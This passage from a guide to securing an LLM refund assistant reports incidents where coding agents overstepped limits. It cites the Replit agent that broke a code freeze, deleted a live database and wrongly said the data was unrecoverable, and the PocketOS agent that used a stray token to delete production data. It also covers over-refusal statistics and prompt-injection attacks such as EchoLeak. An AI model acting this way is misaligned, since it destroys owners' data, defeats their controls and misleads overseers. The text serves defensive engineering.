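| Llama Guard, with financial categories | 2% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, original | 22% | 32% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, with financial categories | 23% | 35% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, original | 17% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AEGIS, with financial categories | 22% | 16% | 0.8% |
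| ShieldGemma, original | 10% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma, with financial categories | 35% | 73% | 32.8% |

On impartiality questions, seven of the eight set-ups caught between 0% and 35%. ShieldGemma with the added categories caught 73%, but it also flagged almost a third of the ordinary questions. Its precision on the red-teaming questions, meaning the share of flagged items that were real violations, was 79%, compared with at least 88% for the others.

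The filters did even worse on the assistants' replies, and none caught more than 25% of the unsafe ones. They also missed harms they were built to catch. No set-up caught even half of the unsafe questions in a category that includes violence, weapons and self-harm.

Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that the added instructions helped so little because the makers had trained each filter on its own list of harms. This fits the results for DynaGuard, which often flagged texts under rules that were no longer in its policy. The red-teamers were trying to get past the system, so the filters might catch more of the clumsy requests that ordinary customers make. Still, a financial firm that relied on one of them alone would have had very little protection.

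### Newer filters and whole company policies

The four filters date from 2023 and 2024. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters, including some newer ones, on examples generated from more than 150 real policies in eight fields. In finance, recall ranged from zero for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety to 86.0% for the smaller of two Granite Guardian models from IBM. The finance examples concern fraud, insider trading and money laundering, which are closer to ordinary crime than Bloomberg's impartiality questions are.

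High recall could also be misleading. Llama Guard 2 caught 82.8% of the finance violations, but its published scores imply a precision of only about 53%. Kang and colleagues had paired unsafe examples with safe ones on the same topic, so flagging examples at random would have given a precision of about 50%. Llama Guard 2 was apparently flagging text because it was about finance, whether or not it was unsafe. Granite Guardian's precision works out at about 95%, so it could distinguish the unsafe examples from the safe ones.

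Tests from 2026 focus on filters that receive a company's whole policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) required a filter to read a conversation and a policy and list every rule that the conversation broke. In the easiest version, the policy had about 16 separate rules. A harder version had about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions, and the hardest used invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows how often two models got the whole list exactly right.

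| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Business policies often contain exceptions, such as a rule that excludes clearance items from refunds. Models often applied an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled it, even though other details ruled it out. They also sometimes marked a chatbot as at fault for a statement it had only quoted or denied.

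Checking one rule at a time greatly improved gpt-oss-safeguard's results on policies with exceptions. It also costs more, because with 29 rules the retailer would run 290,000 checks a month on its 10,000 conversations.

The scoring is stricter than most companies need. The conversations broke five to seven rules on average, and a filter that missed one got no credit for finding the others. If the retailer only has to decide whether to hold back a reply, finding one broken rule is enough. But the test shows little about how often these filters would flag a conversation that broke no rules.

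Models have similar trouble when they have to follow a company's policies themselves. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the policies of 30 invented companies and 900 requests that each involved several policies. The models handled 33.1% of the requests wrongly, with error rates ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the models were also tested on one policy at a time, and their error rates were 2.4–4.2%.

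The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so a retailer should not expect its refund assistant to fail a third of the time. But the problem also occurs in practice. Of 1,000 human-labelled cases from chatbots in use, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others. A retailer that tests each rule separately would miss many of these failures.

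### Why most flagged conversations may be harmless

Even a good filter produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly conversations break its policy. A filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, meaning that it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable conversations. It catches 90 of the 100 violations. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900 conversations, which is 198:

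precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 198) = 31%

More than two thirds of the flagged conversations are therefore harmless, and ten violations still get through. The same filter has a very different precision if violations are more or less common:

| Violations in 10,000 conversations | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

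In a more extreme example from Gehrmann and colleagues, one question in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if the filter catches every malicious question, it will block about 100 harmless ones for each malicious one.

Published test results can hide this problem because violations often make up about half of a test set. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a small filter that reads a policy at run time. The filter correctly classified 89.3% of 1,000 examples, half of which broke their policy. Its scores imply that it caught 413 of the 500 violations and wrongly flagged 20 of the 500 acceptable texts, a precision of 95%. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would catch about 83 of the retailer's 100 violations and wrongly flag 396 conversations, a precision of 17%.

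A supplier may also give the false positive rate per message. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 11% of harmless six-message conversations at least once. The retailer needs to know whether the rate is per message or per conversation before it estimates how many customers the filter will affect.

Low precision is tolerable if a flag only sends the conversation to a person for review. At $5 each, reviewing 288 conversations costs $1,440 a month, or $16 for each violation caught. That is worthwhile if the average violation does more than $16 of harm. Blocking is much harder to justify, because 198 customers with acceptable requests would lose the assistant's help on refund decisions worth about $15,840 in total.

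The retailer can improve precision by using two filters in sequence, as OpenAI does. Suppose that a fast filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. It sends 95 violations and 990 harmless conversations to a slower filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The slower filter flags about 90 violations and 50 harmless conversations, so precision rises to 64%. Almost nine in ten customers never wait for the slower filter. Precision will be lower if the filters make the same mistakes, for example if both flag the word "knife" when a customer returns kitchen knives.

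### How often current models refuse too much

Over-refusal can come from a filter that wrongly blocks a request or from the model itself, though models now refuse ordinary requests fairly rarely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the open-weight model Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of these refusals were probably right, because a few harmful prompts may have remained in the collection. Refund requests are also less sensitive than the average chatbot conversation, so the retailer can hope for a lower rate.

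Models refuse harmless requests far more often when those requests resemble dangerous ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. The models refused 20.0% of the prompts written as legitimate requests, and three of them refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk. A pharmacy or a laboratory supplier could therefore see many more harmless requests refused than a shop that sells coffee grinders.

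Refusals can come from a classifier as well as from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. A classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the refusals. A deployer that sees only the total refusal rate might try to reduce it by rewording the system prompt, which would not affect the classifier.

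Developers sometimes accept such errors deliberately. Anthropic said in its description of Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was more capable in cybersecurity. It expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses while it worked on their accuracy. This may be reasonable for a developer worried about serious cyberattacks, but a security company that builds on the model has to accept the false alarms.

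Over-refusal in a refund assistant may fall hardest on the customers with the most serious complaints. Someone whose heater caught fire, or whose blender blade cut a child's hand, will write about injury or blood. A filter for violent content may flag these messages while letting through a complaint about the wrong colour. The retailer can test the filter on real complaints of this kind before switching it on. It should also compare false positive rates between languages.

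### Softer responses than blocking

When a filter flags part of a reply, the retailer's application can ask the model to rewrite the reply or answer only the permitted part of the request, instead of blocking the whole reply. For example, if a customer who wants to return a gift asks for the buyer's address, the assistant should explain how to return the gift but withhold the address. A fixed refusal would protect the buyer but leave the customer without help.

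Liu and colleagues found that models given such a request tended either to share the permitted information and leak some of the rest, or to withhold too much. For seven of the nine models, the hardest requests were those with a condition that had to be met first, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing an order. Models often gave the information before the condition had been met. The retailer's code can prevent this by withholding the order details from the model until the customer has passed the identity check.

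A warning can be enough when the subject is sensitive but the request is legitimate. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a tool that provides overviews of companies. Its users may need to ask whether a company has a history of using child labour, which a general-purpose filter might block. They suggest adding a disclaimer to such answers and blocking questions that seek confidential market information. They also caution that a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for financial firms.

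Another option is to pass a flagged request to a different model. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published by Interconnects, quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. The share depends on the work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Customers usually get a more useful reply this way than from a refusal, but a deployer that has tested only the main model does not know how the substitute will behave with the deployer's policies and tools.

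The right response depends on how much harm would come from blocking an acceptable reply and from letting a bad one through. The retailer should hold any reply that seems to contain another customer's address until a person has checked it, even if most of these alarms are false. If a customer asks for a coffee recipe, the assistant can steer the conversation back to the refund. Mild rudeness in a reply can wait for a weekly review, as long as the filter checks for threats and slurs before the reply goes out.

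## Protecting confidential data and resisting planted instructions

A filter that blocks a reply containing another customer's address acts only after the model has received that address. The retailer can do more by controlling which data the model receives and where the application can send it.

### How data escapes

Confidential data can leave an LLM application by several routes, and a control on one route may not protect another. For example, Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that access rules for document search do not protect a secret written into the system prompt.

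| Route | Example at the retailer | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Staff paste data into outside tools | An employee asks a public chatbot to summarise a customer's complaint | Provide an approved tool and filter what staff submit |
| Search ignores the asker's access rights | A question about refunds brings up a staff disciplinary file | Check permissions before the search returns anything |
| Users share a memory | The assistant mentions one customer's broken heater to another | Store each customer's memory separately |
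| Logs keep full conversations | A contractor fixing a bug can read thousands of them | Mask personal details, restrict access and delete on schedule |
| Messages and links carry data out | A reply sends order details to a stranger | Let code choose the recipient and allow only approved links |

The retailer needs to keep some logs to settle disputes, but it could mask any names and addresses that did not affect the decision.

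Data that an employee has pasted into a public tool are hard to get back. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, advises companies to verify the exposure, preserve the evidence, contain the risk and check whether they have a legal duty to notify anyone.

### SafeGPT's filters on both sides

*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch confidential data before it leaves the company. The system first uses pattern matching to find items with a fixed format, such as card numbers and software access keys. It then looks for names of people and projects, and compares the text with a map of the company's internal knowledge. It blocks the riskiest prompts, warns staff about others and replaces low-risk details with placeholders. It also uses classifiers to find biased, harmful or rule-breaking replies, which it tries to rewrite.

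The researchers compared SafeGPT with simpler filters on three sets of artificial prompts. Each cell below gives recall, followed by the false positive rate.

| Test set | SafeGPT | Pattern matching alone | Keyword blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 70.0% / 0.0% | 66.7% / 0.0% | 40.0% / 0.0% |
| Toxic and rule-breaking text | 100.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Company scenarios | 68.2% / 78.6% | 68.2% / 50.0% | 100.0% / 50.0% |

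On personal data, the full SafeGPT system caught only two more of the 60 unsafe prompts than pattern matching did. On the company scenarios, keyword blocking did better than the full system on both measures. SafeGPT scored perfectly on toxic text, but the comparison was weak because the other filters were designed to detect card numbers and keywords.

The paper's introduction gives a precision of 92% and a recall of 87%, but its results table implies about 82% and 80% across the three sets. The tests used no real company data, and nobody tried to evade the filter. The most useful finding is that removing pattern matching cut recall on personal data from 70% to 15%. A company could therefore start with pattern matching and add the more elaborate checks only if they improve results on its own prompts.

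### Checking access before the search

If a retailer put all its documents in one searchable store and told the model never to show staff records to customers, the model would still have access to those records, and any customer could try to get it to reveal them. *ARBITER* (2025) tested using a language model to decide what each role in a company may see. The model reached 85% accuracy, which the researchers acknowledge is not yet good enough for deployment.

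A database can make the same decision with an exact rule. Each record lists who may read it, and the search skips any the asker may not read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, cites a test in which this method cut leaks between customer organisations from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. The test alone is modest evidence, because a system with a true leak rate of 0.2% would have a 14% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 queries. But engineers can read the rule and confirm what it does, which they can't do with a learned filter. The survey cites a learned filter for confidential company documents. The filter's recall dropped to 74.35% when users did not name the project they were asking about.

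The rule still depends on correct permissions. If somebody has marked the disciplinary file as public, the search will return it.

People other than the person asking may also see the answer. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. Alice may read everything in her mailbox, but Bob may not. The researchers argue that the assistant should use only material that both may read, unless Alice agrees to share more. They apply the same principle to models that a company trains further on its internal documents. Only people who may read all those documents should have access to such a model, because it could repeat any of them.

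*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that checking identity before the search is not enough, because a model can infer sensitive information from several fragments that are harmless on their own. For example, an assistant that can search every department's calendar and travel bookings might work out that the company is negotiating a takeover. This risk is serious for a company-wide search tool but much smaller for a refund assistant that sees only one customer's orders and a published policy.

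### Why planted instructions work

Access checks do not stop an attacker's instruction inside a document that the assistant is allowed to read. The model receives that document in the same stream of text as the system prompt and the customer's message. The software company Respan contrasts this with databases, where a customer's name never runs as a command if the programmer has marked it as a value. A language model has no enforced boundary between commands and values. The retailer can label an email as untrusted, but the label is only more text, which the model may not follow.

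The security company Reco describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 read a customer record containing a planted request to look up another company's deals. The model ran the search even though its system prompt prohibited following instructions in records. The test shows that a clear instruction can fail even with a strong model, but one case does not show how often this happens, and Reco has a commercial interest in such results.

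Prompt injection ranks first among the ten main risks to LLM applications listed by OWASP (2026), a non-profit that produces security guidance. SC Media lists the others, in order, as disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving an application more power to act than it needs), supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, runaway consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in document search, and unsafe handling of outputs. Hidden context includes the system prompt. OWASP advises companies to assume this prompt can be discovered, so the retailer should never put a password in it.

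The ranking mostly reflects expert opinion. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote of practitioners counts for three quarters of it and 7,714 recorded incidents count for the rest. Ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten and misinformation would have been near the top. OWASP argues that few prompt injection attacks succeed because companies defend hard against them. That is plausible, but practitioners could also be overrating the risk, and a count of incidents cannot show which is true. The retailer should probably expect more losses from misstated policies than from planted instructions, although a single successful attack could expose many customers.

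### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data from it by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that when the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents. The model could then follow instructions in the email, gather sensitive details and produce a reply that made the employee's software send them to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

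The researchers got past three defenses in Copilot: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a list of approved web domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

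According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips some links and images from incoming messages and reportedly lets companies stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Excluding outside messages keeps Copilot from reading instructions an attacker has planted in them, but Copilot then cannot tell an employee what a supplier wrote last week.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, traces the flaw to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. This combination has continued to cause flaws, so closing one route at a time evidently leaves others open. The Next Web describes two later flaws in Copilot, which Microsoft patched in 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports a similar one. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026),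 in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more methods, together named ReLeak.

### What the defences guarantee

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the content it reads. The model stays nearly as useful to the deployer, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will ignore every such instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Newer models do better on some tests. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tried. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

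Results like these depend heavily on the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for planted texts that would make a model use a tool unrelated to its task. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted all 320 tries in only 1% of scenarios.

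In some ways, the test made attacks easier than they would be in practice. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the unrelated actions were mostly harmless, so they looked less suspicious. The attacking agents also received a score after each try, whereas a fraudster who emails the retailer sees only its replies. Hundreds of strange emails might also alert the retailer, but the fraudster could practise privately on the same model, so the retailer shouldn't count on noticing the failed attempts.

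Detection filters block content that resembles a planted instruction. A deployer can add one to any model, though it adds some delay and, like other content filters, raises false alarms. Filters don't guarantee protection either. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted their wording broke twelve defences of various kinds, raising success rates from nearly zero to over 90%. Additional safeguards can still reduce successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that in one setting, attackers targeting an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

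Bhatt and colleagues explain that detection is difficult because the wording of a request does not show whether the sender is allowed to have the information. For example, a manager and an attacker may both email Alice to ask for the same revenue figure. Customer emails are also hard, since nearly every one asks the assistant to do something.

The deployer can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and design the application so that little can go wrong when it does. For example, one component might read outside emails but have no private data and no way to send anything. It would pass only a few checked facts, such as an order number, to the rest of the application. A related system, CaMeL, plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside content, so the content cannot add a step. Bhatt and colleagues object that a planted instruction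 could still make the model hide a secret in a permitted reply. The guarantee therefore covers only what the code prevents, and a secret is safest if the component that writes the reply never receives it.

Such designs can make an application much less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules outside the model. Attacks tailored to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in a workplace messaging application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in an office one, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers warn that they used one weak model and a weak attack, so the low success rate may overstate how well the defence works. A refund assistant should lose less usefulness than a general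 office agent, because it needs only a few tools and its work follows the same few steps each time.

### Permissions for reading customers' emails

Suppose the retailer extends the refund assistant from website chat to its customer service inbox. Anyone in the world can now put text in front of the model. The easiest set-up would give the assistant the whole inbox, the full order database and the ability to email anyone, which is exactly the combination that Willison warns about. It needs far less than that to handle a cracked coffee grinder:

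| Function | Permission it needs | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | The current message and earlier ones in the same case | The rest of the inbox |
| Looking up orders | Orders on the confirmed customer's account | A search by any name or order number |
| Viewing order details | Item, price, delivery date and earlier refunds | Address, phone number and card number |
| Searching documents | Published policies | Staff files and internal notes on fraud |
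| Replying | One text reply to the address on the account | Other recipients, outside links and images |
| Remembering | Notes on this customer's case | Memory shared between customers |
| Refunding | A request that code checks before paying | Direct control of the payment system |

The retailer's code has to establish who the customer is, because an email's sender address can be forged and the model might accept a false claim to own an account. The application could reply to a new case with a link to the retailer's login page and look up the order only after the customer has logged in. The code then adds the account number to every search, so the model cannot change it.

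Suppose an email contains a planted instruction to list other customers' recent orders. The model may follow it and request the list, but the search will return only the sender's own orders. Even a disguised reply cannot reveal another customer's data, because the model has none. The shop is applying Bhatt and colleagues' rule that the model can read only what the recipient may also read.

The restrictions make the service worse for some people. Someone who received the grinder as a gift has no account that contains the order, so a staff member has to help. The assistant cannot tell a customer whether a replacement will go to their old address, although the retailer's code could show the address on a page the customer sees after logging in.

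These permissions protect confidential data but not the refund decision. A customer could still plant an instruction to approve an invalid claim, and a marketplace seller could hide one in a product description telling the assistant to refuse every claim. To reduce this risk, the retailer could have one model call read the email and fill in a short form with the order number, the type of fault and the date the customer noticed it. Ordinary code, which would not receive the email or the product description, would then check the form against the order and apply the policy. If 5% of the 10,000 monthly conversations did not fit the form, staff would handle those 500 at $5 each, for $2,500 a month. A planted instruction could still put a false fault on the form, but the customer could do that as easily by lying.

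## Limiting what the application may do and where people approve it

Even if ordinary code applies the refund policy, the model can still misread an order number and the assistant can refund the wrong order. That refund takes effect at once, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. Suppose a refund takes five steps, and each goes right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole task goes right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). A 50-step task goes right only about 60% of the time. Agents can correct some of their errors, but they can also build on them. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about this problem in agents that repair computer systems, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make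 things worse with further actions based on it. For example, after refunding the wrong order, the refund assistant might close the case and tell the customer that the matter is settled.

Some actions are also hard or impossible to undo. The retailer may never recover $80 sent to the wrong customer, and it cannot recover a deleted order record that has no backup. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, because companies build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Some controls therefore have to work while the agent is running.

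### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a "code freeze", meaning that nothing should change. By SaaStr's account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters but kept changing the code. It also deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies.

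The freeze existed only as text that the model read. Nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing code or deleting data. SaaStr also had not realised that the application used the same database for testing and live use. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's current documentation confirms that a published application gets its own live database. SaaStr thinks this separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze.

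A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder describes it in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential did not work. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

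PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. The backups PocketOS relied on disappeared with the volume, and the most recent other copy was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their booking records from payment records, calendars and emails.

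Railway later recovered the data. Its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes Crane's claim that every token had full powers, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the narrower options obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Although Crane and Railway each had reasons to blame the other, they agree that the token was too powerful and that nothing delayed the deletion.

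Crane also published the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This shows the rules were available to the model but did not stop it. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a model's explanation may not match what caused its behaviour.

### Limits that the model cannot override

The retailer can start with narrow permissions. The refund tool's credential should allow payments only to the card used for the order and should not allow anyone to delete records or change prices. The retailer's code should keep the credential where the model cannot read it.

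A fixed workflow also controls the sequence of steps. The code confirms the customer's identity, finds the order, gets the completed form from the model, applies the policy and only then pays. The model cannot skip the identity check because it does not choose the next step. As with the form, staff will have to handle unusual requests, such as exchanging one item and returning another.

Caps on amounts and rates limit the damage from faults that nobody predicted. In the earlier example, a fault makes the assistant pay each of its 200 daily refunds twice. A daily cap of $20,000 would stop payments after 125 refunds, limiting the cost of the duplicates to $10,000 instead of $16,000. A rule that the payment system refunds each item only once would prevent these duplicates altogether. When the assistant reaches a cap, the remaining refunds should go to staff, because valid claims alone may reach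 the cap on a busy day, such as one after Christmas.

In a trial run, the assistant does everything except the final action. For example, the code could record the refunds the assistant would have issued over two weeks while staff made the real decisions. A preview is also useful for a single large change. Railway lets users see a list of proposed changes before any take effect. An agent's owner would be more likely to stop a deletion if the preview gave the number of live records it would remove.

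The assistant also needs a test system with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. A separate database is not enough if the agent can find a credential for the live one, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating its coding agent as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

The retailer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the code holds each refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel a batch of duplicates, though customers wait a day longer for their money. The delay helps only if somebody checks the refunds in that time. Backups should be kept where the agent's credentials do not give it access.

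For a few actions, the code can wait for a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three companies' approaches. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either approve a proposed action or take over and change its details. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

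The retailer might require approval for refunds over $200 and for a customer's third refund in a month. The assistant must not be able to approve these refunds itself. Crane suggests confirmation by text message or email, but an assistant that reads the retailer's inbox might be able to complete an email confirmation. The retailer should therefore collect approvals in a system that the assistant cannot access.

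Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent that works even if the model ignores instructions. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. The retailer's stop switch should disable the refund credential but let the assistant keep collecting claims for staff. The code should also record each completed step so that nobody finishing an interrupted case pays the same refund twice.

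### How companies limited their agents in 2025

Many companies already restrict their agents in these ways. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams whose agents served real users and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its survey analysis covers the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

In the survey, 68% of the agents ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows with a predefined structure. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict checks before any change reached live systems. Another team's agent diagnosed faults and wrote reports for engineers but could not change anything itself. A third team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

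People also did much of the checking. In the survey, 74% of respondents relied mainly on human evaluation, often alongside other methods, and 52% used LLM judges. Of the teams interviewed, 75% had no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Building a benchmark was expensive, especially in regulated fields with little public data, where it could take months to collect and label examples.

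These percentages are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about evaluation, so even random samples of those sizes would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for the 68% figure and 15 for the 74% figure. The researchers found participants mainly through events and professional networks, so the sample was not random, and most of the teams interviewed were in the Americas. The researchers advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

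The data also date from April to November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Companies may now let agents work for longer with newer models. The study shows that cautious designs were common among teams that had deployed an agent, but it had no comparison group of failed projects, so it cannot show that short workflows made the successful agents reliable.

### Violations spread over several permitted steps

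Limits on individual actions can miss a violation that depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the assistant arranges a replacement for the cracked coffee grinder, and the customer asks for a refund a few messages later. The policy allows either remedy but not both. A check that doesn't take the replacement into account can't distinguish the $80 refund request from a valid one.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this "state-dependent risk". It contains 100 workflows that end in a violation, each paired with a harmless one that ends in the same action. In one pair, an agent publishes a product promotion with or without the required approval. In another, it sends a marketing partner a form that contains either group totals or named customers' purchase histories. Other violations depend on who will receive a message or whether the agent has moved beyond the task the user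 authorised.

The researchers gave an LLM auditor only the final action and the company's policies. They then gave it the earlier steps and relevant business records as well, and had it list the facts that mattered, such as whether an approval existed, before deciding. They measured the difference:

state-reconstruction gain = share of violations caught with the earlier facts − share caught from the final action alone

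The auditor caught 96% of violations with the earlier facts and 9% without them. An auditor that flagged everything would catch every violation, so the researchers also measured the share of harmless twins that the auditor correctly allowed ("constant-action specificity"), which was 94%.

A third measure, residual risk, is the share of risky workflows in which a violation remains after a guardrail acts. The table compares short workflows, where the violation is easy to see, with workflows where the violation depends on earlier steps.

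| Guardrail | Residual risk, easily visible | Residual risk, depends on earlier steps | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 50% | 100% | 98% |
| Rules for each step | 13% | 100% | 98% |
| LLM judge | 10% | 67% | 96% |
| Rules that use earlier steps | 17% | 92% | 98% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the workflow | 8% | 39% | 94% |

Guardrail rules that used the earlier steps still missed most of the violations because they did not identify which facts mattered for the policy.

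The researchers also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at a real e-commerce company. The agent did well on the usual measures, completing 92% of tasks with an outcome violation rate of 8%. But residual risk was 61%, because it includes actions that would break a policy if they went ahead. For example, the agent might have put internal prices in a draft campaign but not yet sent it outside the company. The researchers define residual risk as a share of risky workflows, so the figure does not mean that 61% of all the agent's work broke the rules.

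Cong and colleagues designed the 100 test cases so that the final action would look harmless. This partly explains the 9%, which is not an estimate of how many violations an ordinary company would miss. The LLM auditor agreed closely with human reviewers, but it also measured the residual risk, so its mistakes affect those figures.

The audit took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about $0.0028 per action. At that price, checking one action in each of the retailer's 10,000 monthly conversations would cost $28 a month. The retailer can use ordinary code to catch combinations it already knows about, such as a rule that blocks a refund if the order record shows a replacement. An LLM auditor is more useful for policies that are hard to check against a database field, such as a limit on how much a document may reveal about a customer.

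### When several agents interact

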